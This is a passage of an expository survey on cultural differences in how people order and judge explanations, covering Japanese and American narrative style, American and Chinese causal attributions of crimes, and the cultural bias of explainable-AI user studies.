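Which version meets the criterion "States the main reason first" depends on which reason the grader considers the main one. A grader who blames the video game should pass the first version, which opens with it, and fail the second, which never mentions it. But a grader used to outcome-first writing would probably read the first version's opening sentence as scene-setting, because nothing marks it as a reason. The criterion therefore combines a preference about order with a judgment about causes, and would be unclear even if everyone spoke English.

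Translation can also hide causal links. The Japanese pupil quoted in the University of Waikato post joined the events with the verb ending *-te*, which can mean "and then" or "and so" depending on context, so a Japanese reader can understand the links as causal. The post's English translation only lists the events, and a grader using Rubrik's cohesion criterion would probably mark the translation down for missing links. The closing thoughts about John's feelings and bedtime might also fail on conciseness.

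Checking whether a judge is consistent across languages would not reveal the problem with order. The first version fails "states the outcome first" in both Japanese and English, so a judge who applied that criterion perfectly would reach the same verdict in both. A criterion such as "makes clear what caused the outcome" would be safer, because a writer can meet it in either order.

### How far apart the two countries are

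Long before Watanabe's experiment, researchers in a field called contrastive rhetoric were comparing how people from different cultures organize their writing. Robert Kaplan started the field in 1966 with a study of essays that students had written in English as a second language. According to *Forms of written arguments* (Suzuki, 2010), Kaplan found five types of paragraph organization, for groups he labeled English, Semitic, Oriental, Romance and Russian. Suzuki doubts that the result generalizes. Essays in a second language are also weak evidence about a culture, because students may organize an essay oddly only because their English is limited.

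John Hinds argued in 1987 that Japanese writers leave some connections unstated and expect the reader to make them, according to online notes on Kaplan's paper, *Cultural Thought Patterns in Inter-Cultural Education*. If he was right, applying Rubrik's cohesion criterion literally would penalize Japanese writers as well as Chinese ones. Hinds later claimed that Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Thai writers delay stating their purpose, but he based this on selected newspaper commentaries and case studies, and Suzuki questions how far this claim, too, generalizes.

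In Suzuki's own, more systematic study, 90 American college students and more than twice as many Japanese ones (the paper gives both 229 and 239) wrote a one-page essay in their own language on whether their country should keep capital punishment. Suzuki split each essay into statements and divided the position of the main claim by the total number of statements, so a claim in the last statement scores 1. On average, the main claim came later in the Japanese essays (0.59) than in the American ones (0.27).

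This difference arises mainly because the Americans wrote much more after making their claim. The Japanese essays averaged 4.9 statements and the American ones 9.3. Multiplying these lengths by the claim's average relative position puts the claim at roughly statement 2.9 in the Japanese essays and 2.5 in the American ones. A rubric that required the claim in the first third of an essay would separate the two groups sharply, while one that required it within the first three statements might hardly separate them.

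The Japanese students also differed widely among themselves. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.36, compared with about 0.29 if the claims had been spread evenly from the start of the essays to the end. So many students must have stated their position near the start, and many others near the end. Speech seems similarly mixed. According to online notes on *A Consideration of the Logical Development of the Japanese in Expressing their Opinions*, a study of transcribed interviews, speakers put the conclusion first about as often as last.

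In Suzuki's data, most students in both countries supported their main claim with at least one reason (81% of the Japanese students and 94% of the Americans). The gap was wider for more elaborate reasoning, with 36% of the Japanese students and 68% of the Americans giving two or more reasons for the same statement at least once. Longer essays have more room for reasons, but a difference remained after Suzuki adjusted for length. Everyone wrote about one controversial issue, and Suzuki accepts that people may argue differently about others.

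### School habits or national character

Some of this research treats conventions that people learn at school as national character. Yaguchi (2001), in *An Analysis of Argumentative Essays Written by Jumonji Junior College Students*, calls it well known that the Japanese are generally bad at argument and prefer vague expressions. Yaguchi's classroom evidence was that students checked a friend's reaction before speaking, or couldn't state their opinions clearly. But these students were taking a discussion course meant to be held in English, and plenty of people who argue well in their own language would go quiet in a foreign one.

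Suzuki concedes that labels like "East" and "West" hide differences within groups and ignore people who belong to more than one, but argues that groups often differ on average and that knowing this helps people deal with each other. This argument is reasonable for a diplomat preparing for a meeting but weaker for someone grading a particular pupil, since a Japanese pupil may well be one of those who state their claim first.

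Watanabe's research supports the view that the differences are real but have a lot to do with teaching. In all three countries, the styles pupils used matched what their teachers taught, and teaching changes over time. *国語科教育における論理的思考力育成に関する一考察* (2014), an article on teaching logical thinking in Japanese-language classes, traces a push for more logic and expression to PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. Japan revised its national curriculum accordingly in 2008. A rubric that fitted Japanese pupils in 2001 might therefore not fit a later generation.

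However, a match between lessons and essays does not prove that the lessons are the cause, since both could reflect everyday expectations. The University of Waikato post describes a similar contrast in how people turn down invitations and requests. Japanese speakers often explain at length and in order, while New Zealanders more often give the outcome and then a "because". Researchers in the field have also become more careful about what they count as a culture. Kondo's thesis on argumentative essays in Japan and Uzbekistan, *日本とウズベキスタンを対象とした異文化間レトリック研究*, follows the move from contrastive to "intercultural" rhetoric, which takes account of schooling and of "small cultures", such as a classroom or a profession.

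### What writers do and what readers want

Most of this research records what people write and what schools teach, so it is weaker evidence of what readers accept as good, which is what a rubric should reflect. Masako Watanabe's later work focuses on the reader. According to nishio's notes on her book *What is logical thinking?*, she treats "logical" as the feeling readers get when the elements they need come in the order they expect. But it is hard to infer those expectations from what pupils produce for a teacher. Someone who learned at school to tell stories in order may still want a medicine leaflet to begin with the answer. The Watanabe at Tohoku Gakuin considers neither style superior, but wants future teachers to learn the cause-and-effect style because it helps in international communication.

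*How do schoolchildren think about "logically"?* (Hosaka and Iwanaga, 2013) tested how Japanese elementary pupils read claims backed by evidence when the reasoning connecting the two was left out. The pupils tended to be convinced when the evidence came from source material, and they could supply a connection of their own. That fits Hinds's idea that readers help make the connections. But the pupils had more trouble when they had to build the connection from what they had read, and the number who paid attention to the structure of the argument varied from school to school. The study had no American pupils for comparison, so it can't show that Japanese readers are unusually willing to fill gaps.

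A direct test would be to ask teachers in both countries which of the two versions of John's day is the better explanation. If Japanese teachers also preferred the version that starts with the outcome, "states the outcome first" could be a valid criterion in Japan even though Japanese pupils seldom write that way.

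## How American and Chinese sources explain the same crimes

Watanabe's American and Japanese pupils differed mainly in how they arranged the causes of John's bad day. People can also disagree about which kind of cause matters. One person might say John lost his place as pitcher because he is careless, and another might say it was because two different buses leave from the same stop. Psychologists call character, abilities and lasting beliefs dispositional (or personal) causes. They call roles, pressures and circumstances situational causes.

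For a long time, psychologists assumed that people everywhere overrate personal causes of behavior, a habit they named the fundamental attribution error. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, people each read one student's essay for or against Castro's Cuba, knowing that the student had not chosen the side. They still rated the writers of pro-Castro essays as more sympathetic to Castro than the writers of anti-Castro essays.

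Joan Miller's 1984 comparison of India and the United States cast doubt on whether the "fundamental attribution error" is fundamental. According to the summary in *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001), Americans mostly explained other people's behavior by traits such as recklessness or kindness, while Hindu Indians explained similar behavior by social roles, obligations and the physical surroundings.

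### Fish, newspapers and a survey

Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng made the best-known comparison of American and Chinese explanations in *Culture and Cause* (1994), which contains three studies.

Morris and Peng began by showing high school students in both countries cartoons of a fish near a group of other fish. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (2025) says that the fish joined the group in some scenes, and in others it swam away or the group caught up with it. The students rated how much internal and external factors seemed to influence the fish. Chinese students saw more external influence than American students did, but the two groups did not differ when the cartoons showed physical events instead of social ones. A general Chinese preference for external causes, or a different way of using rating scales, should have affected the ratings for both kinds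 of event.

One study compared how English-language and Chinese-language newspapers circulating in the United States reported two shootings there. In one, a Chinese physics student killed his academic adviser, and in the other, an American postal worker killed his supervisor. The English-language papers focused on the killers themselves, for example their psychological problems, while the Chinese-language papers focused on circumstances such as tense relationships.

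For the third study, Morris and Peng took 9 personal and 19 situational causes from the newspaper reports and asked American and Chinese graduate students at American universities how important each one was. The Americans rated personal causes higher than the Chinese did, and situational causes lower. The Americans also put more weight on character when the killer was Chinese. The Chinese students gave personal and situational causes about equal weight for both killers. The groups differed over whether a change of circumstances might have prevented the murders.

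The survey most closely resembles grading, because the students judged causes that someone else had written. The newspaper study shows only what journalists chose to print.

### Analytic and holistic thinking

Nisbett, Peng and colleagues fitted these results into a larger theory that Westerners tend to think analytically and East Asians holistically, for reasons that go back to ancient Greece and China. Analytic thinkers separate an object from its surroundings, assign it to a category and explain its behavior by rules about that category. Holistic thinkers attend to the whole scene and explain events by the relationships within it.

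This theory also predicts differences in explanations of physical events, and Nisbett and colleagues report some. When the cause of a movement was ambiguous, and might have been water, air or magnetism, Chinese participants referred to the surroundings more often than Americans did. For levers and colliding billiard balls, the two groups gave almost identical explanations. So people may fall back on cultural habits when a cause is uncertain, as it usually is with human behavior, rather than only when they explain social events.

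Some of the differences may instead come from the wording or content of the materials. *Probing the Cultural Constitution of Causal Cognition* describes researchers who take this view, and reports that a change of wording can be enough to shift attention from what caused an event to what was affected. Translating an explanation could therefore change which cause stands out, even for the same reader.

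Some summaries of this research overstated the evidence. *Cultural Variations in Cognition*, a paper published by the US National Academies, stated that the fundamental attribution error "fails to occur" in India, China and Japan.

### The same stories in Taiwan

In *Do Chinese Commit Neither Fundamental Attribution Error nor Ultimate Attribution Error?*, Lien, Chu and colleagues (2006) argued that Morris and Peng's survey had two flaws. First, the Chinese participants were foreign students in the United States, and newcomers with few resources may notice outside pressures regardless of their culture. Some may also have known the student who killed his adviser. Second, the two stories differed in more than the killer's nationality. The postal worker had lost his job, his boss had mocked him, and his colleagues also disliked the management. The student had lost out on a prize and ignored a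 bystander's pleas, which makes him seem odder.

Lien and colleagues therefore gave adapted versions of the stories to 88 students at National Taiwan University and swapped the killers' nationalities in half of them. Each student read one story and rated 28 causes from 1 (not a cause) to 7 (the most important cause). The average ratings were:

| Killer in the story | Personal causes | Situational causes |
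|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese student | 4.71 | 4.04 |
| American student | 4.40 | 3.47 |
| Taiwanese postal worker | 3.69 | 3.81 |
| American postal worker | 3.52 | 3.76 |

Overall, the Taiwanese students rated personal causes higher, the opposite of what Morris and Peng's account predicts. Personal causes scored 4.56 for the student stories and 3.61 for the postal stories, a gap of about one standard deviation, while the killer's nationality made no significant difference to these ratings. Someone who used only the original pair, the Taiwanese student and the American postal worker, would have concluded that Taiwanese people judge their compatriots' characters more harshly, and swapping the nationalities would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

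Lien and colleagues think Taiwanese students do consider the situation, and that doing so can lead them to a personal explanation. The researchers distinguish circumstances such as losing a job, which encourage an act, from those such as the strong Confucian norm against harming a teacher, which discourage it. Someone who takes that norm seriously has more reason to think that a student who kills his adviser must be an unusual person. This account fits the ratings, though the experiment did not test it directly.

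The study shows that the pattern Morris and Peng found among Chinese students abroad does not hold for Chinese people in general. It had no American participants, so it can't show that Taiwanese and American students explain crimes alike.

### Explanations that follow loyalties

For its second study, the Taiwanese team asked 24 supporters of James Soong, who had lost the 2000 presidential election a month earlier, and 20 students who did not support him to rate possible reasons for his defeat from 0 to 100. Non-supporters rated Soong's personal failings higher than supporters did (an average of 69 versus 58) and circumstances lower (40 versus 50). The two groups' ratings hardly differed for Lien Chan, another losing candidate, whom neither group favored, so it is unlikely that one group was just using the scale differently.

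Local raters can therefore be divided even if they all share a language and a culture. A developer who recruits 20 Taiwanese raters to judge explanations of an election, a strike or a scandal also needs to know whom they voted for.

People also adjust their explanations to the person asking. Ara Norenzayan and Norbert Schwarz showed this in *Telling What They Want to Know* (1999) by changing the letterhead on a questionnaire about a mass murder. Participants gave more personal explanations when the letterhead suggested a personality researcher, and more situational ones when it suggested a social scientist. This seems a sensible way to answer a vague question, since the letterhead indicated, in van Fraassen's terms, which kind of reason the asker wanted. The same effect could distort cross-cultural studies, because participants may form different impressions of what researchers at an American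 university and a Chinese one want to know.

### Other newspapers

Nagaoka (2004), in *News reporting in the West and the East*, compared the *New York Times* with the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a large Japanese daily. The American paper gave more personal explanations of crimes by adults, but Nagaoka found no evidence of a difference for youth crime or media scandals. This suggests that newspapers don't simply reflect national habits of thought, which should produce differences on every kind of story.

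Nisbett and colleagues cite research in which East Asians explained scandals in organizations by the character of the group more often than Americans did. "The company has a culture of secrecy" is a dispositional explanation, but the disposition belongs to the group rather than to any single person. It would be hard to classify in a scoring scheme with only two categories, personal and situational.

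The categories "personal" and "situational" may not mean the same thing everywhere, either. Lien and colleagues asked half of their students to sort the 28 causes of the shootings themselves. The students mostly agreed with Morris and Peng's classification, but more than 70% classed three of its situational causes as personal: the killer's desire for revenge, extreme loneliness and temporary loss of reason through anger. Morris and Peng had counted such emotions as situational because they do not last. Reclassifying the causes did not change the results in this case, but a rubric that awarded a mark for "gives a situational cause" would have measured something different in Taipei.

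### Larger and newer tests

In *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, Cao, Carstensen and colleagues gave American and Chinese adults a set of classic tasks, including a crime story based on Morris and Peng's. Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024) report in *Cognitive diversity in context* that only 5 of the 12 tasks showed robust differences in the expected direction. They count the finding about situational explanations among the successes. So the Chinese-American difference has held up in a modern test, although much of the wider theory looks less secure.

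*Cognitive diversity in context*, by the same group, tested children aged 3 to 12, with 108 in the American sample and 117 in the Chinese one. The children heard stories in which two characters both jumped into a pool and both refused to play on a bicycle. They then said whether a character refused because of the kind of person she was or because the bicycle was dangerous. Chinese children gave more situational answers, averaging 0.82 per trial compared with 0.58 for American children. The situational answer fits the evidence better because both characters avoided the bicycle. In both countries, older children gave it more often than younger ones.

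*Culture, causal attributions, and development*, an earlier study, compared American and Chinese four- and six-year-olds. Children in both countries responded to evidence that a person was the cause, but only the American children responded to evidence that the situation was. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese culture simply trains people to notice situations, which should have made situational evidence easier for the Chinese children to use.

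Researchers have also tried to isolate the effect of culture by reminding people of a particular one. In 1997, Ying-yi Hong and colleagues showed Hong Kong students pictures of either American or Chinese icons, such as Mickey Mouse or the Great Wall. The students then rated why one fish was swimming ahead of the others, on a 12-point scale from "the others are chasing it" to "it is leading them". Those who had seen American icons averaged 7.22, closer to "leading" than the 6.28 of those who had seen Chinese icons. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025), in *Are Hong Kongese Still Bicultural?*, repeated the experiment six times with about 2,670 people in total and found no such effect. The averages in their first experiment were 8.83 and 8.66. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* did find the effect, both in Hong Kong and among mainland students, but its Hong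 Kong sample was much smaller, so the larger tests deserve more weight. A few pictures may not be enough to change how people explain the fish's behaviour, but that doesn't show that Americans and Chinese explain things alike.

### What people share

The tendency that Jones and Harris found in 1967 seems to be widespread. *Many Labs 2* repeated 28 psychology experiments, including a version of the essay experiment, with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Participants again inferred a writer's attitude partly from the essay, and FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in a database of replications, records the replication as a success. The result held reliably across laboratories, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Research aims to replicate and improve psychological science* (2018), and one of the researchers was surprised that such varied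 samples produced such similar findings. But the samples were less varied than the number of countries suggests, because about 39% of the participants were in the United States and most of the others were recruited through universities or as paid online workers.

Smaller studies in East Asia help reconcile this with Morris and Peng. Korean and American readers drew similar conclusions about a writer who could not choose which side to argue. When the researchers first made the readers write an essay under the same constraint, the Koreans drew much weaker conclusions about the writer, but the Americans did not change. Lien and colleagues describe a similar result with Japanese and American readers. Both groups inferred an attitude from a long, persuasive essay, but the Japanese did so less when the essay was short and weak. Readers in these countries seem to start from much the same inferences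 and to differ when something draws attention to the situation.

Country averages are also weak evidence about any one person. Carstensen and colleagues cite a study that gave people 10 measures of social orientation and 10 of thinking style. It found little evidence that traits that go together in comparisons between cultures also go together in individuals. So a developer can't assume that a particular Chinese rater will prefer situational explanations.

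### Why "identifies the main cause" is not neutral

Suppose that a rubric for news explanations includes the criterion "identifies the main cause", and that a grader has to apply it to these invented explanations of the post office shooting:

> He had long-standing psychological problems and could not control his anger.

> His managers treated the staff badly and fired him, and he could not find another full-time job.

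Both explanations could be true, but a grader who thinks character matters most will pass the first and fail the second, while one who thinks circumstances matter most will do the reverse. If American graders lean one way on average and Chinese graders the other, the criterion will produce different scores for the same text, even though everyone has understood it. Asking whether the shooting would have happened without a given cause won't resolve the disagreement, since Morris and Peng's participants disagreed about that too.

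A better approach is to specify what needs explaining. The worker's psychological problems are the more informative answer to why he became violent when colleagues under the same managers did not, while the managers' behavior is the more informative answer to why the shooting happened at this post office and not at one with contented staff. American and Chinese graders would probably agree more if they knew which comparison to make, although no one seems to have tested this. Someone still has to choose the comparison, and a team that always asked about the individual would reintroduce the bias.

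Criteria that penalize irrelevant detail have a similar problem, because graders from different cultures may disagree about which details are irrelevant. Nisbett and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read a detective story and marked the facts that were irrelevant to solving it. Koreans marked far fewer facts than European Americans did, and Asian Americans fell in between.

### Behavior, calculations and diagnoses

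Almost all of this evidence is about why people or cartoon fish do things, so it shouldn't be applied to every explanation. *Causal Cognition and Culture* notes that most research on people's beliefs about causes treats physical events as a separate domain with its own way of reasoning. The near-identical explanations of levers and billiard balls suggest that culture matters less where the mechanism is plain. Explaining why a sum comes to 12 leaves even less room for such disagreement, because the reason is a step in the working rather than someone's character or circumstances. Readers may still disagree about how many steps to show.

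Medical explanations can concern both physical causes and behavior. If a doctor says a patient has pneumonia because of a bacterial infection, there is little reason to expect American and Chinese readers to disagree about the kind of cause. But the doctor may also have to explain why the patient stopped taking the antibiotics. "She is forgetful" and "she couldn't afford them" explain behavior, so graders could well differ over them as they did over the shootings.

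## User studies of AI explanations and whom they sampled

A bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans may have to tell an applicant why the system rejected them. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop ways of producing such explanations, and many test them on people. These tests influence which explanations count as good, so it matters who takes part. The crime studies suggest that American and Chinese readers may look for different kinds of reasons, and a researcher who tested only Americans would miss this difference.

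### How researchers test explanations on users

In a typical study, people see an AI system's decisions with or without an explanation, do a task, and then fill in a questionnaire. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) follows this design with loan approvals. Participants made 15 decisions with each AI system, then answered questions about their trust in it and about how correct, complete, coherent and useful the explanations were. The questions about the explanations are in effect a short rubric that users apply. Average trust rose from 2.98 without an explanation to 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one.

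Other researchers ask participants only about the explanations. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (2024), Kopecka, Such and Luck described 28 actions by a household robot to 468 people in the United Kingdom, with one explanation for each action. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how useful the explanation was for understanding the action. In one item, the robot prepared a meal, and the explanation was that a usual mealtime was near.

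Ratings like these can show that people find an explanation plausible, but not that it is faithful to how the system works.

### Who took part in 206 studies

Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, examined who took part in user studies of AI explanations. They searched three databases in July 2022 and found 2,523 papers. They removed duplicates and papers that did not fit, then added 14 found through citations, leaving 206 papers published since 2012. Each reported a study that asked more than five people about explanations of AI decisions.

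Peters and Carman reviewed 206 papers reporting user studies of AI explanations and found that 48.1% did not say where the participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 81.3% had tested only people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. Participants came from the United States in 53 papers, China in 5, India in 4 and Japan in 2. In 93.7% of the 206 papers, Peters and Carman found no sign that the researchers had considered whether culture might affect how people respond to explanations.

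They also recorded how far each paper's conclusions reached. A paper counted as "restricted" if it limited its claims to the people or population studied, and as "unrestricted" if it made even one claim about users, humans or people in general. Among the 107 papers that named a country or region, 70.1% were unrestricted:

| Participants | Restricted | Unrestricted | Share unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
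| Only WEIRD | 24 | 63 | 72% |
| Only non-WEIRD | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| Both | 4 | 7 | 64% |

There was no evidence that the papers with both kinds of participant had the broadest conclusions, although this would be expected if researchers had matched their claims to their samples. There were only 11 such papers, so a modest difference would have been easy to miss.

Peters and Carman each classified the papers independently, with kappas from 0.71 to 0.90. Two researchers from outside the project then classified the conclusions of a quarter of the papers, and agreed with the original classifications at kappas of 0.66 and 0.74. So other people can apply the scheme, but it is strict. Peters and Carman counted one paper as unrestricted because it reported that users "understand" some explanations more readily than others, and their suggested correction only changes the verb to "understood". The 70.1%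 therefore partly reflects how scientists like to write. Peters and Carman also accept that some broad claims may be justified, but they object that the papers rarely gave any reason to think that culture would not matter.

The sampling figures are harder to dispute because they don't depend on judgments about wording. Their main weakness is that the search covered only papers in English. Peters and Carman point out that researchers in China may have published many user studies in Chinese. The search also ended before ChatGPT appeared, so the review includes little on explanations from chatbots. More recent work has not obviously filled the gap, since *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) still describes direct cross-cultural studies of what people want from AI as scarce.

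Peters and Carman repeated the exercise on 34 reviews of XAI user studies, because someone reviewing the literature might be expected to notice the problem. Inter-rater agreement (kappa) was between 0.78 and 0.94. Of these reviews, 28 (82.4%) did not mention that cultural differences might limit the results, and 32 (94.1%) did not comment on the reliance on WEIRD participants. The reviews that drew unrestricted conclusions also numbered 28, including the only one that warned against generalizing too far. One example is Miller's survey of how people explain things, which makes a claim about what "people" rarely expect from an explanation.

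### Explanations that cite a system's inner states

Peters and Carman also argue that the usual AI explanations probably suit some cultures better than others. They note that 88.8% of the studies focused on "internalist" explanations, which cite something inside the system. Many of these use mental language, such as "the classifier thinks". Some XAI researchers defend this style by arguing that people naturally explain one another's behavior by beliefs and desires. But psychological research suggests this habit is weaker in countries such as India and China, where people cite circumstances more. Readers there may therefore prefer "externalist" explanations, which cite things outside the system. Only 7 of the 206 papers considered explanations that invoked social rules, contexts or functions.

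One of their paired examples concerns Wiski, a system that recommends exercises to learners. The internalist explanation, from a real study, is "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" Their externalist alternative is "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!"

Peters and Carman note that none of the 206 studies had tested whether people from different cultures respond differently to the two kinds of explanation. They present this difference as a hypothesis worth testing experimentally.

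The two Wiski explanations would need revising before they were used in that experiment. The second drops the word "thinks" but also adds evidence from other users, so learners in any country might prefer it because it gives them more reason to believe the recommendation.

The distinction between internalist and externalist explanations can also be hard to apply to machines. AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024), a plain-language account of the research, gives an externalist explanation of a flu diagnosis. It cites the patient's fever, sore throat and headache, along with the diagnostic criteria used in the system's training. A chart showing that fever and sore throat counted most toward the diagnosis would be internalist under the review's coding, because it is meant to show how the model weighed its inputs. A patient could reasonably take both explanations to mean roughly that these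 symptoms point to flu.

A bigger uncertainty is whether habits of explaining people carry over to explaining software. Culture made little difference to how people explained levers and billiard balls, so the hypothesis is more likely to hold when users think of an AI system as something like a person. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports that people expect robots that look more human to give more explanations in mental terms.

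How human an AI system seems also varies between countries, but not in a way that supports the hypothesis. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated a chatbot as more humanlike than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.98 against 3.29 on average). If seeming human makes mental language more acceptable, Indonesians might accept "Wiski thinks" more readily than Americans. In some research in Peters and Carman's appendix, however, non-WEIRD participants emphasized that virtual agents are artificial. The hypothesis could still be right, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence about who took part in the studies.

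### Thinking style within one country

*Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024) measured how individuals think instead of comparing countries. The same three researchers later ran the household robot study. They compared goal explanations, which give what an AI system was trying to achieve, with belief explanations, which give what it took to be true, such as that mealtime was near. Holistic thinkers tended to prefer goal explanations, while analytic thinkers tended to prefer belief explanations. Preferences also varied with gender, religion, education and political party.

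The research on crimes would lead one to expect a different result. But belief explanations often describe the circumstances, which holistic thinkers are supposed to care about. "It was close to a usual mealtime" is one of the robot's beliefs, and so an inner state, but it reads as a fact about the situation. The results therefore don't directly test Peters and Carman's hypothesis.

In the UK study, Kopecka and colleagues added explanations that combined a goal with a belief, and a baseline that only restated the action. Each participant rated seven explanations of each type, so the total score for each type could range from 7 to 49. The median was 42 for the combined explanations, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for restatements. About 64% of participants rated the combined explanations at least as high as any other type.

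Thinking style made much less difference than the type of explanation. The questionnaire measured two aspects of holistic thinking. Each extra point for the tendency to see causes in the interaction between an actor and its surroundings was associated with a rise of 0.64 in the score for combined explanations. The tendency to attend to the whole scene instead of its details had almost no effect on the scores for beliefs, goals or combinations.

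Kopecka and colleagues then subtracted each person's score for the restatements, to adjust for people who rate everything highly. Each extra point on the first tendency was associated with a 1.48-point increase in the adjusted score for combined explanations, and each extra point on the second, attention to the whole scene, with a 1.20-point decrease. But most of both effects came from the restatement scores. Each extra point on attention to the whole scene was associated with a restatement score 1.09 points higher, which lowered the adjusted score by the same amount. Neither tendency had a statistically significant effect on the restatement scores by itself, so these results are weak evidence for designing different explanations for holistic and analytic readers.

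The team limited its sample to the United Kingdom because nationality may affect both thinking style and attitudes to robots, and it warns against applying the findings elsewhere.

### Germany and South Korea

*The Influence of Content and Explainability on the Perception* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison between countries. Said, Kang and Potinteu recruited 297 people in Germany and South Korea, using quotas to balance the samples, to study ExplainitAI, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. They varied the topic and how much contextual information the explanations gave. The Korean participants trusted the AI more than the German participants did, reported better experiences with it, and were more inclined to see AI as an opportunity. Participants overall trusted it less on contested topics such as migration than on health or entertainment.

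To show that people in two countries want different explanations, a study has to find an interaction, meaning that an explanation helps one group more than the other. A difference in average trust is not enough. Suppose that Germans gave an average trust rating of 3.0 without the extra context and 3.5 with it, and that Koreans gave 3.6 and 4.1. The Koreans would be more trusting in both cases, but the context would have raised trust by 0.5 in both groups. Said and colleagues report interactions among country, topic and explanation, so the effect of context varied. But an interaction among three factors is hard to estimate reliably with 297 people, and this result needs repeating with a larger sample.

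Ratings of explanations can reflect a general attitude toward the technology. In the UK robot study, participants who felt more positive about the robot gave higher scores to every type of explanation, even restatements, which explain nothing. Scores for restatements rose by 1.56 for each extra point of positive attitude, compared with 0.78 for the combined explanations. If Koreans like AI more than Germans do, they may rate any AI explanation higher, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the explanations work better in Korean.

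A larger experiment covered more countries but did not test explanations. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia and 205 in China chose between AI systems with different traits, in medical, financial or educational settings. Everyone took part in the language of their country. Researchers could adapt this design by offering a choice between two explanations of the same decision. However, the Chinese participants came from a different recruitment platform, so differences between China and the other countries might partly reflect who signs up for each platform.

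### How long an explanation should be in Japanese

Length seems easier to study than inner states. Rubrik's conciseness criterion penalizes unnecessary sentences, but readers in some countries may want more detail than readers elsewhere. Peters and Carman cite research in which Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of unclear situations than Americans did.

Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, tested Japanese explanations on people choosing a route. In the first experiment, participants trusted the AI and accepted its recommendations more when it gave an explanation, but results did not differ significantly between explanations of 100 and 300 characters. The second experiment added lengths of 50 and 1,000 characters. Explanations of 300 and 1,000 characters raised acceptance compared with those of 50, but acceptance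 did not differ among 100, 300 and 1,000 characters, and length had no effect on trust.

Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that lengthening explanations beyond about 100 Japanese characters, or roughly 50 English words, didn't further change what users accepted. This is useful for designing a Japanese route planner, but it doesn't show that Japanese readers want longer explanations than Americans. The study had no comparison country, and Americans might show the same threshold.

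Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of an explanation's quality. Choosing a route is partly a matter of taste, so there may be no wrong recommendation for users to reject. When a system can be wrong, a good explanation should sometimes make people less willing to accept its answer. A long, convincing argument for the wrong medicine would score well on acceptance and trust but could do a lot of harm.

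### Nationality as a stand-in for culture

Almost all of these comparisons sort people by country, which is a crude way to measure culture. A study of almost a thousand people in 11 countries, described by the University of the Philippines, found no clear East-West divide on tests of analytic and holistic thinking. The tests were visual, such as spotting a small shape within a larger pattern, so the results don't rule out differences in how people explain behavior, but they are a reason not to assume that a Filipino user thinks holistically.

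Attitudes to AI also differ among WEIRD countries. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey about using AI for emotional support, found that people in the United Kingdom and the United States were more positive about it than people in mainland Europe, and that the Dutch were the least positive. Results from a study run only in the United States may therefore not hold in the Netherlands. Differences within a country can matter more than differences between countries. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites research in which gender, age and education were strongly associated with attitudes to AI, and national culture played a secondary role.

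Peters and Carman grouped participants by country because the papers seldom reported other details of their backgrounds. They cite an analysis in which other groupings, such as ethnicity, explained little beyond what nationality already did. They suggest that future studies record participants' nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and cultural values, then check which best predicts their responses to explanations.

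The objection barely weakens the finding about sampling. One can criticize researchers for hardly ever testing Indians without assuming that all Indians think alike, and the more Indians differ from one another, the more of them researchers should test. The objection does more to weaken the claim that "collectivist" countries need externalist explanations, because that claim depends on the label being accurate.

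Labeling Japan collectivist can be misleading. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored countries on individualism using answers to the World Values Survey. Japan scored 4.07, above Germany at 3.38 and far above India at 2.08, partly because many Japanese respondents accept divorce and few are very religious. These scores don't measure what kind of explanation people prefer. But all three AI models in the study gave advice that treated Japan as more collectivist than the survey suggests. A developer who asked a model to adapt explanations for Japanese readers might therefore get explanations adapted to a stereotype.

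## English explanations of decisions about non-English texts

Companies often want an AI system to explain itself in English even when their customers write in other languages. For example, a bank customer in India might write in Hindi that a payment has left their account but not arrived, while the support team works in English. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Lost in Interpretation* and say that a model sometimes reports only that the transaction failed, without mentioning that the money has left the customer's account. They tested whether asking for an explanation in English also changes which parts of a text a model cites as its reasons.

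### Changing only the language of the explanation

The team compared three conditions, where "native" means Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali:

| Condition | Language of the text | Language of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | English | English |
| B | Native | Same native language |
| C | Native | English |

In every condition, the model chose a label, copied one to three short passages from the text as evidence, and wrote a brief explanation. The evidence stayed in the language of the text even when the explanation was in English. Conditions B and C used the same texts and differed only in the instruction about the explanation.

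The two models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and the three tasks came from English datasets. In the inference task, the models labeled pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. In the fact-checking task, they labeled claims by whether a passage supports them. In the hate-speech task, they labeled social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The datasets also include human rationales, which are the reasons people gave for the correct labels.

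The language of the explanation could affect the evidence even though the model writes the evidence first, because the model reads the instruction to use English before it writes anything. When the team asked for the explanation first instead, the results hardly changed.

### Three measures of the evidence

Span agreement is the overlap between the words the model cites (M) and the words in the human rationale (H):

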